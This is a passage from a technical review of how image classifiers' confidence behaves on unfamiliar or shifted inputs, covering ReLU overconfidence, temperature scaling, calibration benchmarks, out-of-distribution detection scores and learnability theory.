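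Designers also have to make the system act on the drift. Kang and colleagues gave image classifiers a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar. With ten equally common classes, its optimal constant solution was −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverted to it would abstain. A standard classifier with the same options almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label during training.

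### When each account applies

These findings don't contradict the theorem, because they concern a different kind of unfamiliar input. Multiplying an input by a large number amplifies features the network already responds to, while replacing it with an unrelated picture of normal brightness usually removes them. In Pearce and colleagues' formula, $\lVert z \rVert$ grows without limit in the first case and shrinks in the second. Pearce and colleagues also question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar at all.

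The theorem is therefore most relevant when an input can grow without limit, as elapsed time can. The filtering account suits deep networks with many bounded inputs, such as pixels, when the new images have little in common with the training classes. Both can apply to the same network. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier averaged only 46% confidence on smoothed noise, but modestly scaling random noise raised its confidence to 99.9%.

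Hein and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks by searching for the most confident image close to each noise image. Average confidence reached 100% on all four datasets, with every pixel still in the valid range. Neither account covers blurred or corrupted photographs of known classes, because these keep some of the features the network responds to. Their effect on confidence can only be found by measuring it.

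### Repairs with guarantees

The simplest repair is to train a network to give every class equal probability when the input is noise. Hein and colleagues did this with the noise images that produced the highest confidence they could find, and it greatly reduced confidence on noise. But the result was still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applied. For CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the median factor by which inputs had to be scaled up to reach 99.9% confidence was 9.9 both before and after the repair.

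A guarantee requires a change to the model itself. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, added two density models, which estimate how likely an input is to come from the training data, $p(x \mid \text{in})$, or from a broad collection of other images, $p(x \mid \text{out})$. With $M$ classes and equal weight on the two sources, the final probability is

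$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x,\text{in})\,p(x \mid \text{in}) + \frac{1}{M}\,p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

The combined confidence is a weighted average of the classifier's own probability and an equal probability for every class. Suppose a ten-class network is 99% confident, but the input is nine times more likely under the outside model. The combined confidence is then 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 10%, or about 19%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

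Meinke and Hein built both models from bell-shaped curves and made the outside model's curves wider, so that it always dominates far from the training data. This let them calculate a distance beyond which confidence must be close to $1/M$. They could also certify low confidence for every point within a given distance of a noise image, which rules out the attacks described above for those points. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model of how single cells respond, relies on a related theorem that a density model built on a ReLU network's features gives almost no evidence for inputs scaled up far enough.

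Rashid and colleagues instead added an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary extra class isn't enough, because one of the original logits may still grow fastest. They made the extra logit depend on the squares of the network's features, with positive weights, so it eventually overtakes any logit that grows linearly. In the two-class example, the extra logit could be $x^2 - 3$. At $x = 1$ the network would still give A 84% and the extra class only 4%, but at $x = 5$ the extra class would get practically all the probability.

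Hoffmann and Klein's fix has a weaker guarantee. Their network averages its predictions over many plausible sets of final-layer weights. This provably makes it less overconfident about distant dates than the same network with fixed weights, but doesn't guarantee that its predictions become completely uncertain.

Rashid and colleagues compared several approaches on networks trained on CIFAR-10. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepted. The far-away inputs were random noise multiplied by 10,000. The valid images came from six sets, four of pictures and two of noise.

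| Method | Far-away inputs missed | Valid images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100% | 51% |
| Training for equal probabilities on outside images | 100% | 12% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 6% |
| Density model on the network's features | 0% | 38% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6% |

How well a method catches far-away inputs is a poor guide to how it handles valid images. The density model caught every far-away input and training for equal probabilities caught none, yet the density model missed more than three times as many valid images. The squared extra class did well on both, though it still missed 26% of valid images on CIFAR-100. Its results on valid images probably come from the 300,000 outside images in its training, since the ordinary extra class used them too and did equally well.

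The guarantees also set only an upper limit on confidence, so a classifier that gave every class the same probability on every input would satisfy them. They apply only far from the training data, but many dangerous inputs are close to it. A photograph of scabies can have the same lighting, skin tones and redness as the shingles photographs that a rash classifier was trained on. Proofs about far-away inputs don't show whether any detector can learn to catch such cases.

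## Controlled tests of image classifiers under shift

Researchers test how a classifier handles a foggy photograph or an unfamiliar kind of bear by changing images whose correct labels they know and comparing how far accuracy and confidence fall. Ideally, confidence falls as much as accuracy does.

### Corrupted photographs and temperature scaling

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran one of the first large tests of this kind. They distorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, in 16 ways, each at five strengths. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and ECE rose for every method of estimating uncertainty they tried. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best. Their median ECE across the distorted sets was 0.032, compared with 0.102 for a single network.

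An ensemble of ten networks costs ten times as much to run as one. Temperature scaling is a much cheaper repair, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed after finding that the large networks of the time were overconfident even on familiar images. It divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

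A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The rash classifier's logits of 5, 1 and 0.5 gave shingles 97%. With $T = 2$ they become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and shingles gets 81%. The top class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable on a set of images held back from training. For one 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

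Engineers choose the temperature $T$ on familiar images, so it may not suit unfamiliar ones. In Ovadia and colleagues' ImageNet test, temperature scaling lowered the median expected calibration error (ECE) only to 0.072, and it fell further behind ensembles as the distortion grew.

### Newer models that start out underconfident

Hekler and colleagues found an exception to these results, which had suggested that shift reliably makes calibration worse. They compared six families of image models. ResNet, Vision Transformer (ViT) and Swin Transformer were the older designs. The paper calls the other three, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, current-generation, although they date from 2022 and 2023.

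The researchers tested all six on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five come from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. The other two contain real photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new images collected by the original ImageNet procedure. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images selected because a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, got them wrong.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate than the older ones but less confident than their accuracy justified. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while ViT was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. As distortion grew, both groups made more errors, but ECE rose in the older models and fell in the newer ones. The same split appeared on ImageNet-V2, where ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones.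 On ImageNet-A, calibration became much worse in the older models and hardly changed in the newer ones.

Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six families. In the newer models, this mostly reduced existing underconfidence, so a lower ECE under shift does not show that they recognise unfamiliar images and become suitably cautious. Suppose a model is 86% accurate and 77% confident on clear photographs, and 72% accurate and 70% confident on foggy ones. Its ECE could improve from 0.09 to 0.02, even though its accuracy fell by 14 points and its confidence by only 7. If the fog thickened and the trend continued, the model would become overconfident.

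The newer models still had an advantage because they drifted less towards overconfidence. Most ended up close to calibrated or slightly overconfident, and ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift.

Recalibration can remove that margin of safety. It worked very well on familiar images, improving both models and cutting ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. But correcting an underconfident model means raising its confidence, and the correction also applies to distorted images, where the model was less underconfident. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, and the study's three more elaborate methods also raised it at those levels. Recalibration also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2 and ConvNeXt's on ImageNet-A. Testing only on familiar images would not have revealed this harm.

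The newer models' unusual behaviour disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the model families on photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the test photographs in 15 ways. ECE rose with the error rate in every family, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, although ConvNeXt kept the lowest ECE. Hekler and colleagues attribute the earlier robustness to training, especially extensive pretraining (earlier training on a larger collection) on similar images. That can't be the whole explanation, because ViT was also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and still behaved like the older models. The study compared finished models rather than varying one part of the training at a time, so it doesn't show which part mattered.

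### Unfamiliar varieties of familiar things

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers to name broad categories and tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. One classifier, for example, learned "bear" from two kinds of bear and then had to recognise others. Unlike fog or blur, this shift leaves no visible trace in the image, and the correct label is still "bear".

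The largest test, ImageNet-25, has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in the training data and 3,872 held out. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch gave these results:

| | Familiar subtypes | Unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 60.7% |
| Average confidence | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.217 |
| AUROC for separating right from wrong answers | 0.931 | 0.783 |

Accuracy fell by 30 points, but confidence fell by only 11. Confidence also fell less than accuracy for every other network and dataset in the study. Accuracy fell much less on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, dropping by 7 to 13 points on unseen species.

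For a warning signal, the fall in AUROC is more worrying than the rise in ECE, because it means wrong answers became harder to pick out. Su and colleagues also measured the error rate when the network classifies only the share of images it is most confident about. Averaged over all possible shares, that error rate rose from 1.1% to 19.6%. Part of this rise reflects a higher error rate overall, but the fall in AUROC doesn't, since AUROC doesn't depend on how many errors there are.

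The averages combine categories with very different results. The network had trained on 117 kinds of dog, and its accuracy on dogs fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%. It had trained on three kinds of big cat, and its accuracy on big cats fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, with an average confidence of about 86%. ImageNet-25 has a separate category for cats, which may account for many of the errors on big cats.

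Classifiers were generally less overconfident on unseen subtypes of a category when the training data contained more subtypes of it (rank correlation −0.82). Variety itself seems to be responsible. In a further experiment, Su and colleagues kept the number of training images per category fixed and raised the number of subtypes from one to four, and the gap in ECE between familiar and unseen subtypes shrank from 0.306 to 0.226. A hospital that wants fewer confident errors on unusual rashes might therefore gain more from collecting pictures of new kinds of rash than more pictures of common ones.

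Su and colleagues then checked whether confidence stays this high whenever accuracy falls. They applied 15 kinds of distortion to the familiar images and estimated how strong each kind had to be to reduce accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. For the same loss of accuracy, distortion lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average across four datasets, compared with 9.9 points for the unseen subtypes.

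The comparison is limited because it used only ResNet-50, and on iNaturalist only three of the 15 distortions could match the accuracy loss. On ImageNet-25, distortion lowered confidence by 18.6 points and accuracy by about 30, so the network became overconfident on distorted pictures too, though less so.

### Attempts to restore the signal

Temperature scaling helped only modestly. With a temperature chosen on familiar subtypes, the ECE on unseen subtypes fell from 0.217 to 0.178 on ImageNet-25. The biggest improvement was on iNaturalist, where the ECE fell from 0.193 to 0.083, which was still six times the ECE on familiar species.

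As a diagnostic, Su and colleagues also chose a temperature using the unseen images and their correct labels, which nobody would have in practice. This lowered the ECE to between 0.02 and 0.05 on unseen subtypes but raised it to about 0.10 on familiar ones. A single temperature therefore can't calibrate both groups well, and using two would require knowing which images are unfamiliar.

Even the ideal temperature wouldn't restore the lost AUROC. Su and colleagues argue that rescaling confidence scores doesn't change their order. For temperature scaling, this is strictly true only with two classes. With more, changing the temperature can affect which of two images gets the higher confidence, but engineers don't choose the temperature for that purpose, and there is little reason to expect the new order to be much better.

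Su and colleagues tested how well three standard scores detected the unseen subtypes on the ResNet-50. The maximum softmax probability separated unseen from familiar subtypes with an AUROC of 0.723 on ImageNet-25, and the energy score, computed from the raw logits, reached 0.711. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, the softmax score flagged only 12% to 16% of images from unseen subtypes on the three ImageNet-based datasets and 6% on iNaturalist.

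The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training categories, did slightly worse than chance, at 0.453. The likely reason is that training a network to label every kind of bear simply "bear" doesn't require it to distinguish between them, so a new kind produces much the same features as the old ones. This resembles the feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues blamed for most detection failures.

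Pretraining helped more. The researchers replaced the network's lower layers with ones already trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, which include none of the unseen subtypes:

| Change from familiar to unseen subtypes | Trained from scratch | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 30.3 points | 28.0 points |
| Fall in confidence | 11.2 points | 14.5 points |
| Rise in ECE | 0.192 | 0.128 |
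| AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for detecting unseen subtypes | 0.453 | 0.747 |

The pretrained network lost almost as much accuracy and was still badly overconfident, but its confidence followed the drop in accuracy a little more closely, and its features differed noticeably for unseen subtypes. This is probably because it had learned to tell 1,000 classes apart rather than 25.

Pretraining also nearly removed the contrast between novelty and distortion. For each point of accuracy lost to unseen subtypes, the network trained from scratch lost 0.37 points of confidence and the pretrained one 0.52. For distortion, the figure went from 0.76 to 0.56. So the two came together partly because confidence responded more to novelty, and partly because it responded less to damage, which is not an improvement. (The matched comparison above implies a starting figure nearer 0.6 for distortion, so the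 paper must have calculated this one differently.)

### Why the two studies differ

Hekler and colleagues found underconfident models whose expected calibration error (ECE) improved under shift, while Su and colleagues found overconfident models whose ECE got much worse. The type of network doesn't explain the difference, because both studies tested ConvNeXt. Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt was underconfident on familiar images. Su and colleagues trained a smaller ConvNeXt from scratch. Its confidence was 95.4% on familiar subtypes and 86.7% on unseen ones, but its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 61.3%.

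In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new medical scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. Classifiers built on foundation models (large models pretrained for general use) were consistently better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. A further test indicated that this advantage came from the pretraining, not the models' size.

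Roschewitz and colleagues also found that some training methods hold confidence down by design. Label smoothing sets the network's target for the correct class at about 95% instead of 100%, and entropy regularisation penalises it for concentrating its probability on one class. Using both together roughly halved the ECE under shift on Living-17, one of the datasets in Su and colleagues' study, but calibration on familiar images often got worse. This pattern closely matches the behaviour of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and Hekler and colleagues list regularisation among the possible causes of the underconfidence, though they didn't test it.

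Pretraining on similar images doesn't always help. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into features) on satellite and aerial photographs with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Almost all became more overconfident as the damage increased, and those pretrained on satellite or aerial images were worse than those pretrained on everyday photographs. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, both groups had an ECE of about 0.02 in clear conditions. Under moderate cloud, ECE rose to 0.44 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.25 for the others.

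Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the specialised encoders had learned to ignore disturbances. Their features changed less when cloud covered the scene, so confidence stayed high even though the cloud hid the useful information. The evidence is only correlational, but if this explanation is right, training a model to be robust can also make it less likely to signal uncertainty.

The type of shift matters too, but the two studies can't show by how much. The newer models in Hekler and colleagues' study were pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, from which Su and colleagues took their unseen subtypes, so those subtypes would probably not have been new to ConvNeXt or EVA. Neither study tested such models on subtypes that were definitely absent from their pretraining data, so it is unclear whether a margin of underconfidence would be enough to keep them from becoming overconfident on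 truly unfamiliar subtypes.

In both studies, accuracy fell faster than confidence under shift. The results differed mainly in how each model's confidence compared with its accuracy before the shift. Expected calibration error (ECE) under shift also reflects that starting point, so it is a poor measure of whether a model's confidence responds to unfamiliar inputs. A better measure compares the change in confidence with the change in accuracy, and also tests how well confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

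Several methods improve calibration without any images from the new conditions. Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated pictures of textures to the images used to choose the temperature. This improved calibration under shift for single networks but often did harm in ensembles. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, removed fine detail from some of the training images to make the network rely more on shapes, and blocked training steps that would have worsened calibration on familiar images. Calibration error fell by 40% on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. *TrustMix* (2026) reports the lowest or joint lowest ECE of the recalibration methods it compares on severely distorted ImageNet photographs, including with a ViT. Better calibration under distortion doesn't guarantee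 that a method can pick out individual errors on a new subtype.

### From benchmarks to use in the field

Benchmarks can show that a model fails under a given shift, but not how often that shift occurs. That frequency strongly affects what share of a detector's alarms are correct. Suppose 2% of 10,000 images show unseen subtypes, and a detector flags 5% of familiar images and 14% of unseen ones, roughly as the softmax score did on ImageNet-25. It would raise 518 alarms, 28 of them for unseen subtypes, and miss the other 172 images of unseen subtypes. If half the images showed unseen subtypes, 700 of its 950 alarms would be correct.

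Average results also depend on the mix of images in the test. Su and colleagues gave every category about equal weight, so big cats counted as much as dogs. The classifier would score much higher than 60.7% in a phone app that mostly receives pictures of dogs, and far lower on a camera in a big-cat reserve. The images in ImageNet-A were chosen because a ResNet-50 had failed on them, so the set is bound to make ResNets look bad compared with models that make different mistakes.

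Artificial distortions may be a poor substitute for real shifts in the data. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore chose realistic shifts, citing earlier evidence that findings from artificial ones don't always carry over. Even so, all their test images belonged to one of the model's classes, while in use some inputs belong to none of them.

A buyer can't avoid these problems by choosing the model that is best calibrated on clear images. When Lehmann and colleagues ranked their encoders by ECE, the rankings in clear conditions and under moderate cloud had a correlation of only 0.07, where 0 means no relation. Their results also show that a repair may not transfer to another setting. Ensembles were the best method in Ovadia and colleagues' tests but couldn't make up for the damage here. However, Lehmann and colleagues' ensembles varied only the last layer on top of a shared encoder, so all five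 members received the same misleading features, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained each network separately.

The most direct check is to label a sample of images from the place where the model will work and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on them. This would reveal a common problem, such as a new scanner that affects every image, but it is much less useful for rare problems. If subtypes missing from the training data make up 2% of the images, a sample of 500 will contain only about ten of them, too few to estimate how often the model is confidently wrong about those subtypes.

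## Tests of methods that flag unfamiliar inputs

Because a labelled sample from the field contains few rare cases, engineers also want a detector that flags an unfamiliar input the first time it appears. Most detectors compute a score from a trained classifier and flag the input when the score crosses a threshold. They work well when new inputs clearly differ from the training data, but poorly when a new class resembles a familiar one. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the classifier's errors on familiar ones.

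### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is low when no label clearly beats the others but ignores the overall level of the logits. The energy score keeps that information:

$$S(x) = \log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The rash classifier's logits of 5, 1 and 0.5 give an energy score of 5.03. Subtracting 10 from each logit leaves the softmax confidence at 97% but lowers the energy score to −4.97. The energy score therefore measures how strongly the network responds to any of its classes, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

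The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. Engineers calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features normally vary within a class. For an input with features $h$, the squared distance to the nearest class is

$$D(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

The score measures how unusual the features are, given how much they normally vary. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. Moving three units from the class average along the first feature adds 9 to the squared distance, but the same move along the second adds only 0.09.

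Ensembles provide another signal, which is disagreement between separately trained networks. If $M$ networks give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar p$, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have 50% each. If two networks both give an ambiguous rash 50% for shingles and 50% for hives, the total is 1 bit but the disagreement is zero, because their probabilities match. If one gives shingles 99% and the other gives hives 99%, the average is still 50% each, but the disagreement is 0.92 bits. High disagreement suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. Disagreement is near zero when both networks give the same label a probability near 100%, even if that label is wrong.

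### Why an uncertain label or an unusual feature is a poor test of novelty

In a position paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures what a detector needs, which is the probability that an input came from a different source. Scores computed from logits reflect uncertainty about which label is right, and Mahalanobis distance reflects how unusual the features are.

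Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so their labels can be uncertain even though the images are familiar. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores also did little better than chance on a group of unfamiliar striped patterns, because the networks were about as confident on them as on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

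Methods that use a network's features can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, to classify airplanes, cats and trucks. It was right about 95% of the time, but it could do this without learning how cats differ from dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence it gave real trucks.

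Training on only two or three classes does little to make a network learn varied features, so these examples could exaggerate the problem. Li and colleagues therefore tested four networks trained on all 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector wouldn't have, then tested it on features it hadn't seen. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets, and the researchers call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error.

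Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, largely because it included features irrelevant to the test. Restricting it to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images. Directions that helped with one dataset also made detection worse on others, so an engineer would have to know in advance what sort of unfamiliar input to expect.

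"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle was limited to flat boundaries and the last hidden layer. Earlier layers may contain information that the last one discards. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) compares the pattern of activity across several layers with the typical pattern for the predicted class. The paper reports that this method detected both misclassified and unfamiliar images better than earlier methods on one convolutional network and one transformer.

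### Larger models, outlier training and ensembles

Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies, and larger models with broader pretraining helped most. They measured the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the standard 1,000, the energy score's miss rate was 78% with a ResNet-50 and 47% with a very large transformer pretrained on internet images. The oracle's error for that transformer was still above 5%.

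Pretraining may help partly by making the test images less unfamiliar. ImageNet-OOD comes from the larger ImageNet collection, and detection improved sharply in models pretrained on that collection. This is useful if engineers can pretrain on the kinds of objects the system will encounter, but the result provides little evidence about how well detection works for objects that are also missing from the pretraining data.

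Another remedy, outlier exposure, is the training for equal probabilities on outside images that Rashid and colleagues also tested. With $\ell$ as the usual training loss and $u$ as equal probabilities, the network minimises

$$\text{average of } \ell(f(x), y) \text{ on familiar images} \;+\; \alpha \times \text{average of } \ell(f(x'), u) \text{ on outside images}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outside images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes from other sources or with added distortion. A rash classifier trained this way might handle scabies more cautiously but make more mistakes on blurred photographs of shingles.

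Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar images in the test. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The argument against ensembles is more theoretical. As training data accumulate, fewer networks remain consistent with them, so an ensemble's members should disagree less, even on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues demonstrated this using a distribution over the weights of a final layer on top of fixed features. As the training set grew, detection became almost as poor as with a single set of weights.

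That experiment is weak evidence about ordinary ensembles, whose members can learn different features and continue to disagree. Ovadia and colleagues' ensembles did well on distorted photographs, but those photographs belonged to known classes, and separately trained networks won't necessarily disagree about a photograph from a new class.

A detector that skips the classifier and directly estimates how common each input is among familiar data can flag the wrong inputs. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of −3 is much rarer among familiar data than a reading of 1.5, so the detector would flag −3 first. But −3 is about 3,000 times more likely to come from the familiar source than the unfamiliar one, while 1.5 is 2.7 times more likely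 to come from the unfamiliar source.

Detection depends on the ratio between an input's probability under familiar data and its probability under unfamiliar data, and familiar data can supply only the first. Meinke and Hein therefore included a model of outside images in their repair. In one test by Li and colleagues, a model of ImageNet features became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as the researchers made it fit the familiar data less well.

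### Where detection works

Detectors can be nearly perfect when unfamiliar inputs are obviously different from familiar ones. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022), at least seven detectors separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers almost without error. The study then searched variations of the unfamiliar images for the ones each detector was most likely to accept as familiar, and found failures that the standard test had missed.

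Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), the most direct response to Li and colleagues, describes a detector for scanned documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326 when memos were supposed to be the unfamiliar class. The model had trained on memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937. Mahalanobis distance also scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on three other document types the model hadn't seen.

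Balachandran presents this as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, which the corrected tests partly support. Across 19 of these tests, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples from both groups scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. In the hardest case, online posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored only 0.51 to 0.60. Faulty tests of this kind also seem uncommon. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs flagged only one, which was probably difficult rather than faulty.

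Current detectors still often miss unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 ImageNet photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes that the original annotators had put in one of them. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". The team tested eight classifiers with 21 detection scores each. The best combination, a seven-billion-parameter model with a variant of Mahalanobis distance, had a miss rate of 64.4%. Adding models that match images to text didn't bring the rate below 51%.

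These images are unusually hard, since they had already misled people and make up only 1.3% of the ImageNet validation set. One strong classifier's miss rate on them was 3.8 times its rate on NINCO, an earlier hand-checked collection of new classes. The benchmark therefore gives a good idea of what happens when an unfamiliar object closely resembles a familiar one, but it should not be used to estimate the average miss rate.

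No score is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using four training datasets and unfamiliar images at three levels of similarity to the training data. On convolutional networks, scores such as energy did best when the images were similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew less similar. On transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an input's features could not be reproduced from a compressed description of the training features.

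Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found a way to choose among scores without examples of unfamiliar images. They measured how tightly each class's features cluster and how evenly the classes are spaced, then used these measurements to predict a shortlist of suitable scores. On a type of network not used to build the predictor, the best score on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest fixed choice and the best available score. This partly answers the objection that engineers can't choose a detector in advance. They would still have to pick one from the shortlist, though, and even the best available score may be poor.

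### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

Li and colleagues also report a test on text, in which a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Detection based on its scores missed at least 95% of examples from an unfamiliar dataset of image captions. But that dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many examples correctly, and flagging them all would have interrupted those correct answers.

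Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a detector by how many of the classifier's errors it catches. One of their examples is a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on 93.7% of the original images and 80.4% of brightened copies. Suppose the classifier receives 10,000 of each, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images flags every brightened copy. The detector would catch 1,960 of the 2,590 errors, or 76%, but 8,040 of its 10,000 alarms would be for images the classifier had labelled correctly.

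When an input belongs to a new class, the classifier's answer is always wrong, so flagging the input never discards a correct answer. But Guérin and colleagues found that even a perfect detector of these inputs would typically miss more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. That figure depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar and the classifier were 96% accurate on the rest, it would make 396 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector would then catch only about 20% of the errors.

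The usual way of scoring detectors can discourage useful warnings. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) points out that standard tests penalise a detector for flagging a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises testing detectors against an "outlier" label that is unrelated to whether a particular classifier fails.

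The choice of test affects which method looks best. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 models and found that some feature-based detectors were close to chance at separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on softmax probabilities were best at that task on both types of network they tested. Engineers could use a softmax score to catch ordinary errors and a second score to catch unfamiliar inputs. However, if each score wrongly flagged 5% of familiar inputs, together they could wrongly flag up to 10%.

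### What familiar examples alone can teach a detector

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not, in general, learnable from familiar data alone. "Learnable" here means that, with enough familiar examples, the detector's error rate comes as close as desired to the lowest that its chosen family of rules allows. The main obstacle is overlap, where the familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same input. The right decision about such an input depends on how often each source produces it, and familiar examples contain no information about the unfamiliar source.

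Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs never produce the same input. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps. Some gaps contain familiar inputs missing from the examples and others contain unfamiliar inputs, and the detector can't distinguish between them.

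Detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. Anything within $\tau$ of a familiar example must be familiar, so the detector can accept those inputs and flag the rest. Suppose the familiar examples are readings of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.9, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The detector accepts readings from 1.5 to 3.4 and flags a reading of 4. That alarm may be false, but the detector never accepts an unfamiliar reading, and false alarms become rarer as it collects more familiar examples.

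The number of examples needed depends on how the familiar data are spread out. Garov and Chaudhuri could set a limit on this number that holds for every case only by also assuming that the familiar data fit within a region of known size. Other assumptions can replace the assumption of a gap, such as a known limit on how sharply the probability of familiar inputs changes from one point to the next.

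Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks often have helpful properties like these. The gap must exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Cats and dogs differ in photographs, but there was almost no gap between them in the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. A network with richer features could restore the gap, which may be why broad pretraining helps.

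### Conformal prediction when the data change

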